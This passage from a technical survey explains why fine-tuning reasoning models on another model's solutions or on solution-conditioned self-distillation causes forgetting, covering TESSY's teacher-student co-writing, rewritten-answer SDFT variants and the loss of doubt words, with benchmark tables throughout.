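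The skill was also easy to restore. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so at 16.5% the model was probably often answering with something that wasn't a label. A few reminders of the format would fix much of that. Llama 3 8B got no such quick recovery from GSM8K's training problems, probably because it had to write out whole solutions and the examples showed it a different way to write them. Reynolds ran each setting once and tested no third ability, so the experiment can't show whether the MultiNLI examples protected any ability other than MultiNLI.

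## A reasoning model trained on a stronger model's code solutions

Mixing in a model's own text does not always work. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Qwen3-8B's programming by training it on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, but Qwen got worse at programming. When they replaced half of the solutions with Qwen's own, it regained less than a third of the ability it had lost. Having the two models write each reasoning trace together worked much better.

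### What the new solutions did to Qwen3-8B

GPT-OSS-120B picked out the programming-contest problems from two public collections of training data. The researchers discarded the original responses and drew 80,000 questions, 37,000 of them unique. They then generated new responses in several ways and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, for up to nine passes. Scores in the table are percentages, and "LiveCodeBench-V5" refers to problems from August 2024 to February 2025.

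| Training responses for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.1 | 18.8 | 69.2 |
| All by GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 | 8.7 | 66.5 |
| Half by GPT-OSS-120B, half by Qwen3-8B | 45.5 | 11.9 | 61.6 |
| Best of five by Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 18.3 | 66.8 |
| Written jointly (TESSY) | 62.9 | 25.4 | 70.1 |

The 1:1 mix recovered about 30% of the loss on LiveCodeBench-V5 and OJBench. It recovered nothing on LiveCodeBench-Pro, a separate set of contest problems. The original model scored 25.4% there, the teacher-only model 22.1% and the mixed model 22.0%.

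On AIME 2025, the mixed model scored 4.9 points lower than the teacher-only model. The scores are consistent with 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems. The estimate used for the medical experiment gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for the difference between two such scores, so the gap is probably not just sampling noise. It could still come from the randomness of training. The mixed model also scored lower on AIME 2024 but higher on GPQA-Diamond and on a set of olympiad problems, so mixing did not generally hurt performance outside programming.

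Training on the Qwen responses that GPT-OSS-120B judged best changed little, because Qwen would have written much the same text anyway. Self-distillation, in which Qwen wrote its responses after seeing the teacher's reference answer, lowered its OJBench score to 14.2%. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of up to 40% in mathematics performance when the model writing the responses is given this kind of help.

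*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on outside data from OpenThoughts, one of the two collections that supplied the questions above. The model's score fell from 50.9% to 42.5% on newer LiveCodeBench problems and from 70.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025. This was a side result in a paper about faster text generation, which gives few details of the training.

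Training on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions hurt Qwen mostly in programming, the subject of the training. The teacher-only model lost between 3.3 and 13.8 points on four programming tests, but an average of only 2.2 points on four math and science tests. Strictly speaking, most of this is failed training rather than forgetting, since the new data was meant to improve Qwen's programming. But a model that had only failed to learn would have stayed at 55.1% on LiveCodeBench-V5. Qwen seems to have replaced a way of solving problems that it was good at with one it was bad at.

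### How TESSY divides the writing

Huang and colleagues blame the teacher's style. GPT-OSS-120B tends to start with "We need to", while Qwen3-8B tends to start with "Okay, let's see". In their conference slides, they call this an accent and argue that the student learns to copy the accent instead of learning the reasoning.

Their method, TESSY (Teacher–Student Cooperation Data Synthesis), starts from the training loss, which apart from a constant is a KL divergence summed over all tokens. The researchers split the sum into two parts:

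L = L_capability + L_style

Capability tokens make up the solution, such as code, numbers and steps of deduction. Style tokens connect them, such as "wait" or "for example". Suppose the student gives "We" a probability of 0.002 as the first word of a trace. If the teacher always starts with "We", that one token adds −ln 0.002 ≈ 6.2 to the loss, and learning it makes the student no better at programming. If the student writes the style tokens itself, they already follow its own probabilities, so the loss on them, L_style, starts near zero and the student mostly has the solution left to learn.

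TESSY produces such text by having the two models take turns, starting with the student. The current model writes up to 20 tokens, continuing from everything written so far, and a small classifier called the boundary predictor labels each new token as style or capability. TESSY then cuts the student's new text at the first capability token, or the teacher's at the first style token, a step called "rollback". After a cut, the other model takes over. If there was nothing to cut, the same model writes up to 20 more tokens.

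In an invented example, the task is to count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to T. Each draft is 20 tokens long, counting each word, symbol and punctuation mark as one token and "let's" as two.

| Writer | Draft | Part kept |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Okay, let's see. I could compare every number with every other number, but that would be | Okay, let's see. |
| Teacher | Count each number in a table, then look up T − x for each x. We need to | Count each number in a table, then look up T − x for each x. |
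| Student | But wait, should I sort the list first? Sorting takes time, and then I would have to | But wait, |
| Teacher | if x is half of T, it pairs with itself, so look up T − x before adding | All of it, so the teacher continues |
| Teacher | x to the table. Each pair is then counted once. Now let's write the code for this | x to the table. Each pair is then counted once. |

The student might then write "Okay, that should work" and end the trace. After that, it writes the whole final answer, including the program, without the teacher.

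The student's "But wait," enters the trace, but its slow plan of comparing every pair does not. The teacher then has to continue with an objection, so a style word can change the reasoning that follows it. Huang and colleagues themselves mention evidence that words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" help models reason, so the line between the two kinds of token is less clear than the formula suggests.

There is one boundary predictor for each writer, both built on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. To train them, the researchers took 100,000 excerpts of each model's reasoning and had GPT-OSS-120B mark the transitions, fillers and tone-setting phrases. The predictors don't need that much data. With 500 excerpts, the student trained on the resulting text scored 24.0% on OJBench, compared with 26.5% with the full set. (Both runs used 40,000 training examples.)

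GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 78% of the tokens in TESSY's finished data, probably a larger share than in the 1:1 mix of whole examples. Yet TESSY raised the programming scores, while the mix lowered them.

### Why mixing whole examples fails here

In the 1:1 mix, half of the traces open in the teacher's style and half in the student's, and the question doesn't indicate which to expect. As with the missing traces discussed earlier, the loss is lowest when the model gives each style of opening a probability of one half. Once the model starts in one style, it will probably continue in it.

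Such a model should score about halfway between one trained on the student's responses and one trained on the teacher's, which would be 47.9% on LiveCodeBench-V5 and 13.5% on OJBench. The actual scores were a little lower, at 45.5% and 11.9%. A simple way to check this explanation would be to count how often the mixed model's traces open with "We need to".

Mixing in general dialogues protected abilities that the new examples did not cover, so the model could answer the new tasks in one way and everything else in another. Here, though, the tests contain the same kind of problem as the teacher's examples. Qwen's own examples train the model back towards its old style, but every line of the teacher's examples still trains it towards the new one.

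In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) find a similar conflict in individual tokens. They use the term "confident conflicts" for places where the model is nearly certain of the next token but the training text has a different one. A low probability for the training token isn't enough to identify these conflicts, because the model may be undecided among many options, and then the token may be worth learning. Forgetting almost disappeared when they excluded from the loss the tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy (how spread out the model's predictions are).

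Their full method keeps every token but gives less weight to those where the model is certain. After training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics, the average of three general tests fell by 4.6 points with plain SFT and by 1.0 with this weighting, while the mathematics scores were nearly equal. The result doesn't directly explain Qwen3-8B's worse programming, because these were instruction-tuned models and the losses were in general abilities. But it does support the idea that particular tokens in the new examples cause the harm, and adding other examples doesn't remove those tokens.

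Mixing whole examples can work, though. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics solutions, 20% written by the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and 80% by the 3-billion-weight version. The trained model averaged 45.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.7% when the large model wrote all the solutions and 39.4% when the small one did. Some of these tests have very few questions, but the mixture also did better on MATH, scoring 65.8% compared with 57.5% and 60.3% for the two alternatives.

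Li and colleagues' setup differed in two ways that probably matter: the teacher came from the student's own model family, and it wrote only a fifth of the examples, the share that worked best among those they tried. Huang and colleagues tried only the 1:1 ratio, so a small share of GPT-OSS-120B's solutions might have done less damage, or even helped.

### How much of the damage is style?

Several variants of the experiment change which model writes the trace and which writes the final answer. The table gives the student's OJBench score for each combination. The bottom right entry is for the best-of-five data.

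| Writer of the trace | Teacher writes the final answer | Student writes the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| Both, taking turns | 11.9 | 25.4 |
| Student | 14.0 | 18.3 |

Having the teacher and student take turns writing the trace raised the score by 3.1 points when the teacher wrote the final answer. Letting the student write only the final answer raised it by 3.8 points, and doing both raised it by 16.7. On LiveCodeBench-Pro, the corresponding gains were 2.3, 2.3 and 14.6 points.

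Either a trace or a final answer in the teacher's style was enough to remove most of the benefit, whereas one might expect the two gains to add up to about 7 points on OJBench if style tokens simply added to the loss separately. The final answers may also differ in more than style. In an example from the paper, GPT-OSS-120B's answer includes lemmas, a correctness proof and a running-time analysis, while Qwen's answer explains its approach in a few bullet points.

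Teacher errors are unlikely to be the main cause. In a smaller experiment on science, the researchers kept only responses with correct answers to about 3,000 questions. Training on GPT-OSS-120B's responses still lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA-Diamond score from 60.2% to 55.1%, while training on TESSY's raised it to 62.9%.

Huang and colleagues also tried prompting the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, to imitate the style of a sample response from the student, Qwen. The teacher's final answers closely resembled Qwen's, but training Qwen on the teacher's responses still caused a severe loss in performance. Huang and colleagues suspect that a prompt cannot control the style of a long reasoning trace.

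Using LoRA at rank 8 increased the performance loss from training on the teacher's solutions. Adding a separate system prompt to the teacher's examples, and using it again during testing, raised the teacher-only model's OJBench score from 8.7% to 14.0% and its LiveCodeBench-Pro score from 22.1% to 24.7%, though both remained below the original model's scores. (The paper's text attributes these gains to the wrong tests, as its baseline scores show.) In the chat-answer experiment, a similar label let models keep their old way of reasoning on prompts without the label. The scores reported here are only for the new system prompt, so Qwen may have kept more of its programming ability without that prompt.

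Trace length is a more serious alternative to style as an explanation. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were on average about 7,600 tokens longer than TESSY's, and the tests limited Qwen's reasoning to 40,000 tokens. A student that copied the teacher's long traces could reach that limit before finishing hard problems, even if it had learned the reasoning well.

The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, also had this trouble. In a direct test on OJBench of the models that wrote the training data, TESSY's joint responses beat GPT-OSS-120B's by 11.0 points with a limit of 40,000 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B was still 6.0 points behind with 48,000 tokens and slightly ahead with 64,000.

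In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), student models trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts each ended up reasoning for about as long as their teacher. The strongest teacher scored 27.0% on the paper's benchmark, but the student trained on its answers scored the lowest of the students, at 19.7%. Testing the Qwen model trained only on the teacher's solutions with a 64,000-token limit would show how much of its drop in score comes from running out of tokens.

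### Other teachers and other students

The damage depended heavily on the teacher. On OJBench, Qwen3-8B scored 16.7 points higher with TESSY than with teacher-only data when GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher, 3.5 points higher with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.1 points higher with Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen3-8B. The 1.1-point difference is two or three problems and could easily be chance.

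A comparison of word use doesn't support the idea that the ranking reflects how much each teacher's style differs from Qwen3-8B's. Huang and colleagues compared how often each model uses each word, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Qwen3-235B's similarity to Qwen3-8B was 0.899, GPT-OSS-120B's was 0.849 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.846. DeepSeek-R1 is thus about as different from Qwen3-8B as GPT-OSS-120B is, yet it did much less harm. Word counts ignore the order of the reasoning, so they may miss the difference that explains the ranking.

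GPT-OSS-120B's traces may also be hard for any student to learn from. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, paired 11 teachers with five students on mathematics, and GPT-OSS-120B was the second-worst teacher for every student. Qwen2.5-7B reached 40.7% with its traces and 52.0% with those of Qwen3-8B, which is weaker at mathematics. All of these students were pretrained-only models, with no practised way of reasoning to lose. (The two papers share an author and a laboratory.)

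Yang and colleagues also found a measure that predicts which traces will teach a student well. They divide the sum of the tokens' ranks among the student's predictions by the sum of their surprisals, −ln p, where p is the probability the student assigns to the token. A token ranked second with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0, so its ratio is 0.67. A token ranked 200th with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of 29. The best traces had low ratios, which means that their tokens tended to have low probabilities but still rank near the top of the student's predictions. TESSY's joint traces may have the same property.

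The student mattered as much as the teacher. The table shows changes in OJBench scores after training on data from GPT-OSS-120B, in percentage points.

| Student | Teacher-only data | TESSY |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −10.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.7 | +10.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5.6 | +6.7 |

Of the three students, only Qwen3-8B got worse after training on the teacher's solutions. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, these solutions gave most of the gain that TESSY did on OJBench, but on LiveCodeBench-V5 they raised its score from 34.7% to only 38.3%, compared with 52.1% for TESSY. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had been trained more thoroughly than the Llama model and so had more ability to lose. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also thoroughly trained, and they suggest it didn't get worse because of its larger capacity. Both explanations are plausible, but with only three students, it's easy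 to find a separate explanation for each result.

They also tested whether the model that writes the style tokens has to be the one that trains on them. Qwen3-8B scored 1.9 points lower on OJBench when Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is better at programming, wrote the style tokens in its place. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 2.8 points lower when Qwen3-8B wrote them, but that could be because the smaller model's final answers are weaker. The first result can't be explained that way, so it is better evidence for matching the writer to the student, though the difference is only four or five problems.

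### Starting from the pretrained-only model

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base, the pretrained-only version, which has less to lose, on the same data. On OJBench it scored about 7.3% with the teacher's solutions and 7.8% with TESSY's, far below the 18.8% that Qwen3-8B scored without any further training. They conclude that giving up the reasoning training Qwen's developers had already done hurts performance more than forgetting does.

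After training on the teacher's solutions, the finished Qwen3-8B scored 8.7% on OJBench, only 1.4 points more than the base model trained on the same solutions. On this test, the finished model had lost almost all the advantage its earlier reasoning training gave it.

### Cost and limits

TESSY needs both models running, and it discards part of what they write. In the invented trace, the five drafts contain 100 tokens and TESSY keeps 58. Switching between models every few tokens is also slow, and Huang and colleagues say their software runs slower than the method should allow. The teacher has to continue a half-written trace, which rules out services that don't let users supply one. If the two models divide words into tokens differently, TESSY drops the last word of a span to avoid mismatched fragments.

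Training used 32 NVIDIA H200 processors and needed many passes over the data. Even with TESSY's data, Qwen3-8B got worse at programming at first and returned to its original level only by the third pass. Its OJBench score peaked at 26.1% after the eighth. A hospital that trained for one or two passes, as is common, might see only the initial decline.

All the main runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate that Sun and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, so a lower rate might have reduced the damage from the teacher's solutions.

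TESSY's traces were shorter even than Qwen3-8B's own, apparently because the student, which usually writes the end of the trace, stops as soon as the teacher's steps look sufficient. This saves tokens in training and in use. But GPT-OSS-120B overtook the joint responses once it had 64,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that involving the student in the writing lowers the maximum quality of the data. For problems that need very long reasoning, the teacher's own traces may contain solutions that TESSY's miss because they end too early.

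## Rewriting the new lessons in the model's own words

TESSY needs two models to write every trace together. A simpler method is to show the original model each reference answer and have it rewrite the answer in its own style. The rewritten answer then replaces the reference answer in the training data, so the dataset still has one response per question.

Rewriting the new lessons in the model's own words protects instruction-tuned models from forgetting fairly well. But a model that is given the answer before it writes is less likely to hesitate or check its work, and a reasoning model trained on such text can lose much of its mathematical ability.

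### Restating the answers before training

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the original model a question and its reference answer, and told it to write its own response using the answer as a guide. This response replaced the reference answer in the dataset, except on mathematics problems where a program found that the two final answers differed. They then trained the model on the resulting dataset with ordinary SFT.

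In an invented example, the reference solution is "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31". The model might write, "Each of the 3 boxes holds 12 eggs, so there are 36 eggs. Five are broken, which leaves 31." The lesson is the same, but the model already assigns this wording a high probability.

The table gives scores in percent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained with LoRA. OpenFunctions tests calling software functions, HumanEval tests writing short Python programs, and MagiCoder is a set of programming examples.

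| Training data | Responses | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| OpenFunctions | Reference | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | Reference | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| | Rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder | Reference | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| | Rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

Rewriting prevented almost all of the loss in arithmetic caused by training on function calls, but only about a quarter of the loss that training on MagiCoder caused on each of the other two tests. Small differences on HumanEval mean little because it has 164 problems, so the gap between 13.4% and 15.2% is just three problems.

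The effect on general helpfulness was much larger. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 805 everyday requests with those of an older OpenAI model. It preferred the original Llama's answers 66.0% of the time. That fell to 23.4% after training on GSM8K's reference solutions, probably because the model had picked up their terseness. After training on the rewritten solutions, it was 66.7%. Rewriting did less to preserve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The share of safe responses fell from 88.9% to 54.8% with the reference solutions and to 65.6% with the rewritten ones.

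Yang and colleagues also tried rewriting only some of the answers, and the model kept more of its old abilities as the rewritten share grew. The benefit was smaller in Llama 3 8B, a newer model. Training it on function calls lowered its GSM8K score from 81.6% to 77.8% with the reference answers and to 79.5% with rewritten ones.

### Correcting the model's own attempts

The rewritten answers are a fixed dataset, and the model drifts away from them as it learns. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead sample fresh text from the model throughout training. Both groups call their method self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT.

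In the 2026 method, the student receives only the question x and writes a response y. The teacher is the same model with a demonstration c, a reference response to that question, added to its prompt. The teacher writes nothing. It processes the student's response and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The loss is

L(θ) = KL(p_θ(·|x) ‖ p(·|x, c))

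which is the average of ln [p_θ(y|x) / p(y|x, c)] over responses the student writes.

Suppose a hospital's guideline recommends doxycycline for some infection. When the student's response reaches the name of the drug, the student gives amoxicillin a probability of 0.7 and doxycycline 0.3. The teacher, with the guideline answer in its prompt, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this token is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.36 − 0.33 = 1.03 nats

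For most other words, the two sets of probabilities barely differ and the loss is close to zero. Training therefore changes the student's probabilities mainly where the demonstration changes the teacher's. That includes words like "wait", if the teacher is less likely to produce them with the answer in its context.

In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the forward KL divergence, still computed on text the student had written. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The student learned less when the teacher was fixed at the original weights, and training became unstable when the teacher used the student's current weights.

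Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on chemistry, tool use and medicine in separate runs. Each cell of the table gives the score on the new task, then the average score on six tests of older abilities.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
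| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

After SFT, the repair method from Thinking Machines trains the model to match the original model's probabilities on general prompts. Models trained with self-distillation forgot less than models repaired this way and learned more of every new task.

They then trained one model on all three tasks in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with SFT its performance on each task dropped once training moved on to another. The paper plots the scores on a scale where 0 is the original model's score and 1 is the best score either method reached, so the curves don't show the losses in percentage points.

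The SFT baseline is probably weaker than it needed to be, because the researchers chose its settings by their score on the new task. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.1 points and lost 12.1 on older abilities. Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT better and gained about as much with far less forgetting, which removed self-distillation's advantage on that task.

On tool use, the researchers also had the teacher write responses in advance and trained the student on those, which is close to the 2024 method. The student did better than with plain SFT but worse than with self-distillation, so sampling from the student improves results beyond what the change of wording does.

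Self-distillation works only if the model can make good use of a demonstration in its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-weight Qwen learned less from self-distillation than from SFT, while the 7-billion-weight model scored 4 points higher than with SFT and the 14-billion-weight model 7 points higher. Self-distillation also needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. The student sometimes picks up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text", when its own prompt contains no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

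One experiment trained the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers without reasoning traces. SFT lowered its medical score from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. The average response fell from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 with SFT and to 4,180 with self-distillation. This is a good result for a hospital that has only final answers to train on, though Shenfeld and colleagues don't report what happened to the model's mathematics.

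### New facts and soft targets

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that Shenfeld and colleagues' method often taught the new task poorly. They propose a variant, gold-conditioned distillation. The teacher still has the reference answer in its prompt, but both models process that answer instead of a response by the student. Where the next word of the answer is "weight", the teacher might give "weight" a probability of 0.6 and "mass" 0.3, and the student learns those probabilities. SFT would push the probability of "weight" towards 1.

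The table compares the methods on tool use and on 400 questions about news from after the models' training. Each cell gives the score on the new task, then the average score on older abilities.

| New task and model | Before | SFT | Shenfeld and colleagues' method | Gold-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
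| Tool use, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 61.2 |
| News, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 57.4 | 10.3 / 59.7 | 38.0 / 57.9 |
| News, Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0 / 62.0 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 38.8 / 54.4 |
| News, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 / 66.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 65.1 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

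Shenfeld and colleagues' method preserved older abilities best in six of the seven comparisons, but it also learned less than SFT in six, so some of the protection comes from not learning much. It barely taught the news, and Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates without closing the gap. They suggest that a student with no knowledge of an event gets its response wrong from the start, and that the teacher's probabilities for the rest of that response carry little information.

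Shenfeld and colleagues had reported the opposite. After training with their method, Qwen2.5-7B answered 89% of questions about natural disasters of 2025 fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. But their teacher's prompt contained a Wikipedia article as well as the answer, and the training data had about 100 questions per article. When the teacher's prompt contained only the article, accuracy fell to 75%. The news dataset had only short answers to 400 questions, which may be too little for the method.

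Gold-conditioned distillation usually learned more than SFT but forgot roughly as much. Its average on older abilities was between 0.3 points lower and 1.4 points higher than SFT's. A likely reason is that the student still learns to write the outside text, even though its targets are softer. At tokens where the teacher was unsure, the original model gave the reference token an average probability of 0.10. SFT raised this to 0.94 and gold-conditioned distillation to 0.86.

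### A theory of why self-distillation forgets less

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) prove that self-distillation can avoid forgetting in a simplified model of reasoning. They represent reasoning as a path through a graph. Each node is a state of the argument, such as an equation, and similar states form a cluster. Moves within a cluster are routine, like rearranging the equation, and moves between clusters are the key steps. The model solves a task by reaching the right cluster.

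SFT trains the student to copy every step of a correct path, including the routine ones. In self-distillation, the student generates its own path, and the teacher receives a hint containing only the key steps of a correct path. Training then changes the student's probabilities only at the nodes where those key steps begin.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the pretrained model is already good at routine moves and gives every key step at least a small probability. The second is that related tasks never require different key steps from the same node, so they can conflict only in routine moves.

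Under these assumptions, self-distillation on later tasks never lowers the probability of a key step that the model has already learned, and the guaranteed success rate on each old task stays the same. A second theorem is that SFT drives the probability of an old solution path towards zero if the path conflicts with the new task. However, self-distillation leaves the model's mistakes in routine steps uncorrected, whereas SFT can remove them.

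A simulation with four tasks matched the prediction. After learning all four in order, the self-distilled model solved each with a probability of 0.98. The SFT model had solved each task almost perfectly just after training on it, but its final probabilities were 0.003, 0.100, 0.304 and 1.000.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about conflicts, which rules them out at exactly the places that self-distillation changes. Uemura and Suzuki call the assumption strong but reasonable, since similar tasks share reasoning steps. They also ran a test with Qwen3-1.7B, in which self-distillation on probability problems preserved the model's algebra performance and SFT did not. However, the model chose among labelled next steps instead of writing out its reasoning, and the researchers had picked training paths on which SFT especially damaged algebra performance.

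A real demonstration is also much less selective than these hints. It usually contains a whole response and can change the teacher's probabilities at any token, including the routine words that connect the steps of reasoning.

### How seeing the answer removes doubt

Kim and colleagues found that giving the teacher the solution sharply changes the probabilities it assigns to words such as "Hmm" and "wait". The divergence between student and teacher averaged 0.076 nats per token, but it was 0.52 for "Hmm" and 0.29 for "wait". The teacher gives these words a low probability because it already has the solution, and the student learns to leave them out.

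The researchers varied how much of the solution the model could see and how many different problems it trained on. To test the first, they took 100 mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in 12.5% to 50% of attempts, and had it write responses with different information in its prompt. They counted how often the responses used ten words that express doubt or a change of direction, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe" and "check".

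| In the prompt besides the problem | Correct | Average tokens | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop in doubt words comes from shorter responses. But doubt words also became less frequent, falling from 14.0 to 4.7 per thousand tokens.

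Kim and colleagues then ran SFT on two sets of the model's own correct responses, with 800 in each. The model wrote the first set from the problem alone and the second with the full solution in view. Training on the second set is nearly the 2024 method applied to a reasoning model.

| Training of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
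| Responses written from the problem alone | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

The model wrote both sets, and every response was correct, but training on the second set cut its AIME score by more than half. Training on the model's own words is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting if the model wrote them under conditions that won't hold later. However, the responses in the second set were also about a sixth as long, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the loss of doubt and how much from the shorter length.

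Sampling from the student during training didn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 mathematics problems using a method similar to Shenfeld and colleagues', with the full solution in the teacher's prompt. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, which would take it from 54.7% to around 32%. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it to 56.0%. Qwen3-8B's score in reasoning mode fell by 12% and Qwen3-1.7B's by 46%, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also fell below its original score. A learning rate ten times lower only delayed the decline. Removing the reasoning trace from the teacher's copy of the solution reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

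### Narrow tasks and varied ones

The second variable, the number of different problems, helps explain why other researchers saw gains. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, on between 1 and 512 problems. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. A few familiar kinds of problem need little exploration, so the model can stop expressing doubt without doing worse on them.

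Training lowered the model's scores on competition problems outside the training set. The drop was largest for the models trained on the fewest problems, but even training on the whole collection left the model below its original score.

The chemistry questions are a narrow task of this kind. Kim and colleagues counted only six main types among 2,400 questions, and the test questions are of the same types. Shenfeld and colleagues took their chemistry task from the same collection. Four of their six tests of older abilities are also multiple-choice, and none requires long mathematical reasoning. Their models could have stopped checking long solutions without scoring lower on these tests. The two papers therefore don't really contradict each other, although nobody has yet run both sets of tests on the same trained models.

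### Is the missing doubt the cause?

One example in the paper is an AIME problem about placing digits in a grid with two rows and three columns. The self-distilled model correctly works out that each column must add up to 9 and that the top row must add up to 8. It then leaves out the row condition, counts ten choices for each column, and answers 1,000. The model trained by reinforcement learning rechecks its constraints several times and gets the right answer, 45.

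In a more systematic test, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten doubt words during reinforcement learning, even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing these words does some harm, but it doesn't show that their suppression explains the whole loss under self-distillation. Penalising ordinary words such as "might" and "check" could also disrupt reasoning in other ways.

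Expressing more doubt does not always help. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), doubt words became more common during self-distillation, and wrong responses contained more of them than correct ones. A variant that kept the frequency of doubt words stable gave shorter responses and higher accuracy. Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement. One published form of self-distillation switches reasoning mode on for the teacher and off for the student. Kim and colleagues found that this can lengthen the student's responses at first.

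Telling the teacher to express uncertainty helped only a little. It raised the number of doubt words in responses written with the solution in view from 8.8 to 31.4, far below 182.5, and the mathematics scores still fell substantially. Masking parts of the solution in the teacher's prompt worked better in *MASS* (2026). Doubt words dipped slightly and then gradually recovered, whereas ordinary self-distillation kept suppressing them. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) instead limits the teacher's influence at tokens where the student spreads its probability across several continuations.

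These repairs address a problem in the loss. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher completely, so it trains the student to copy the teacher's confidence as well as its knowledge. Updating the teacher during training can make this worse. Kim and colleagues got better results with the original model as a fixed teacher, because an updated teacher becomes more confident and makes the student more confident in turn. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that a fixed teacher held back learning on their tasks.

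### Deciding what to put in the prompt

Rewriting is safest when the task has short answers, new cases resemble the training examples, and the model can already do part of the work. Assigning diagnosis codes fits this description, provided the hospital doesn't also need the model for difficult reasoning. A difficult diagnosis is closer to competition mathematics, because the model must consider several explanations and reject most of them. If it trains on text it wrote after being shown the diagnosis, it may learn to settle on the first plausible explanation.

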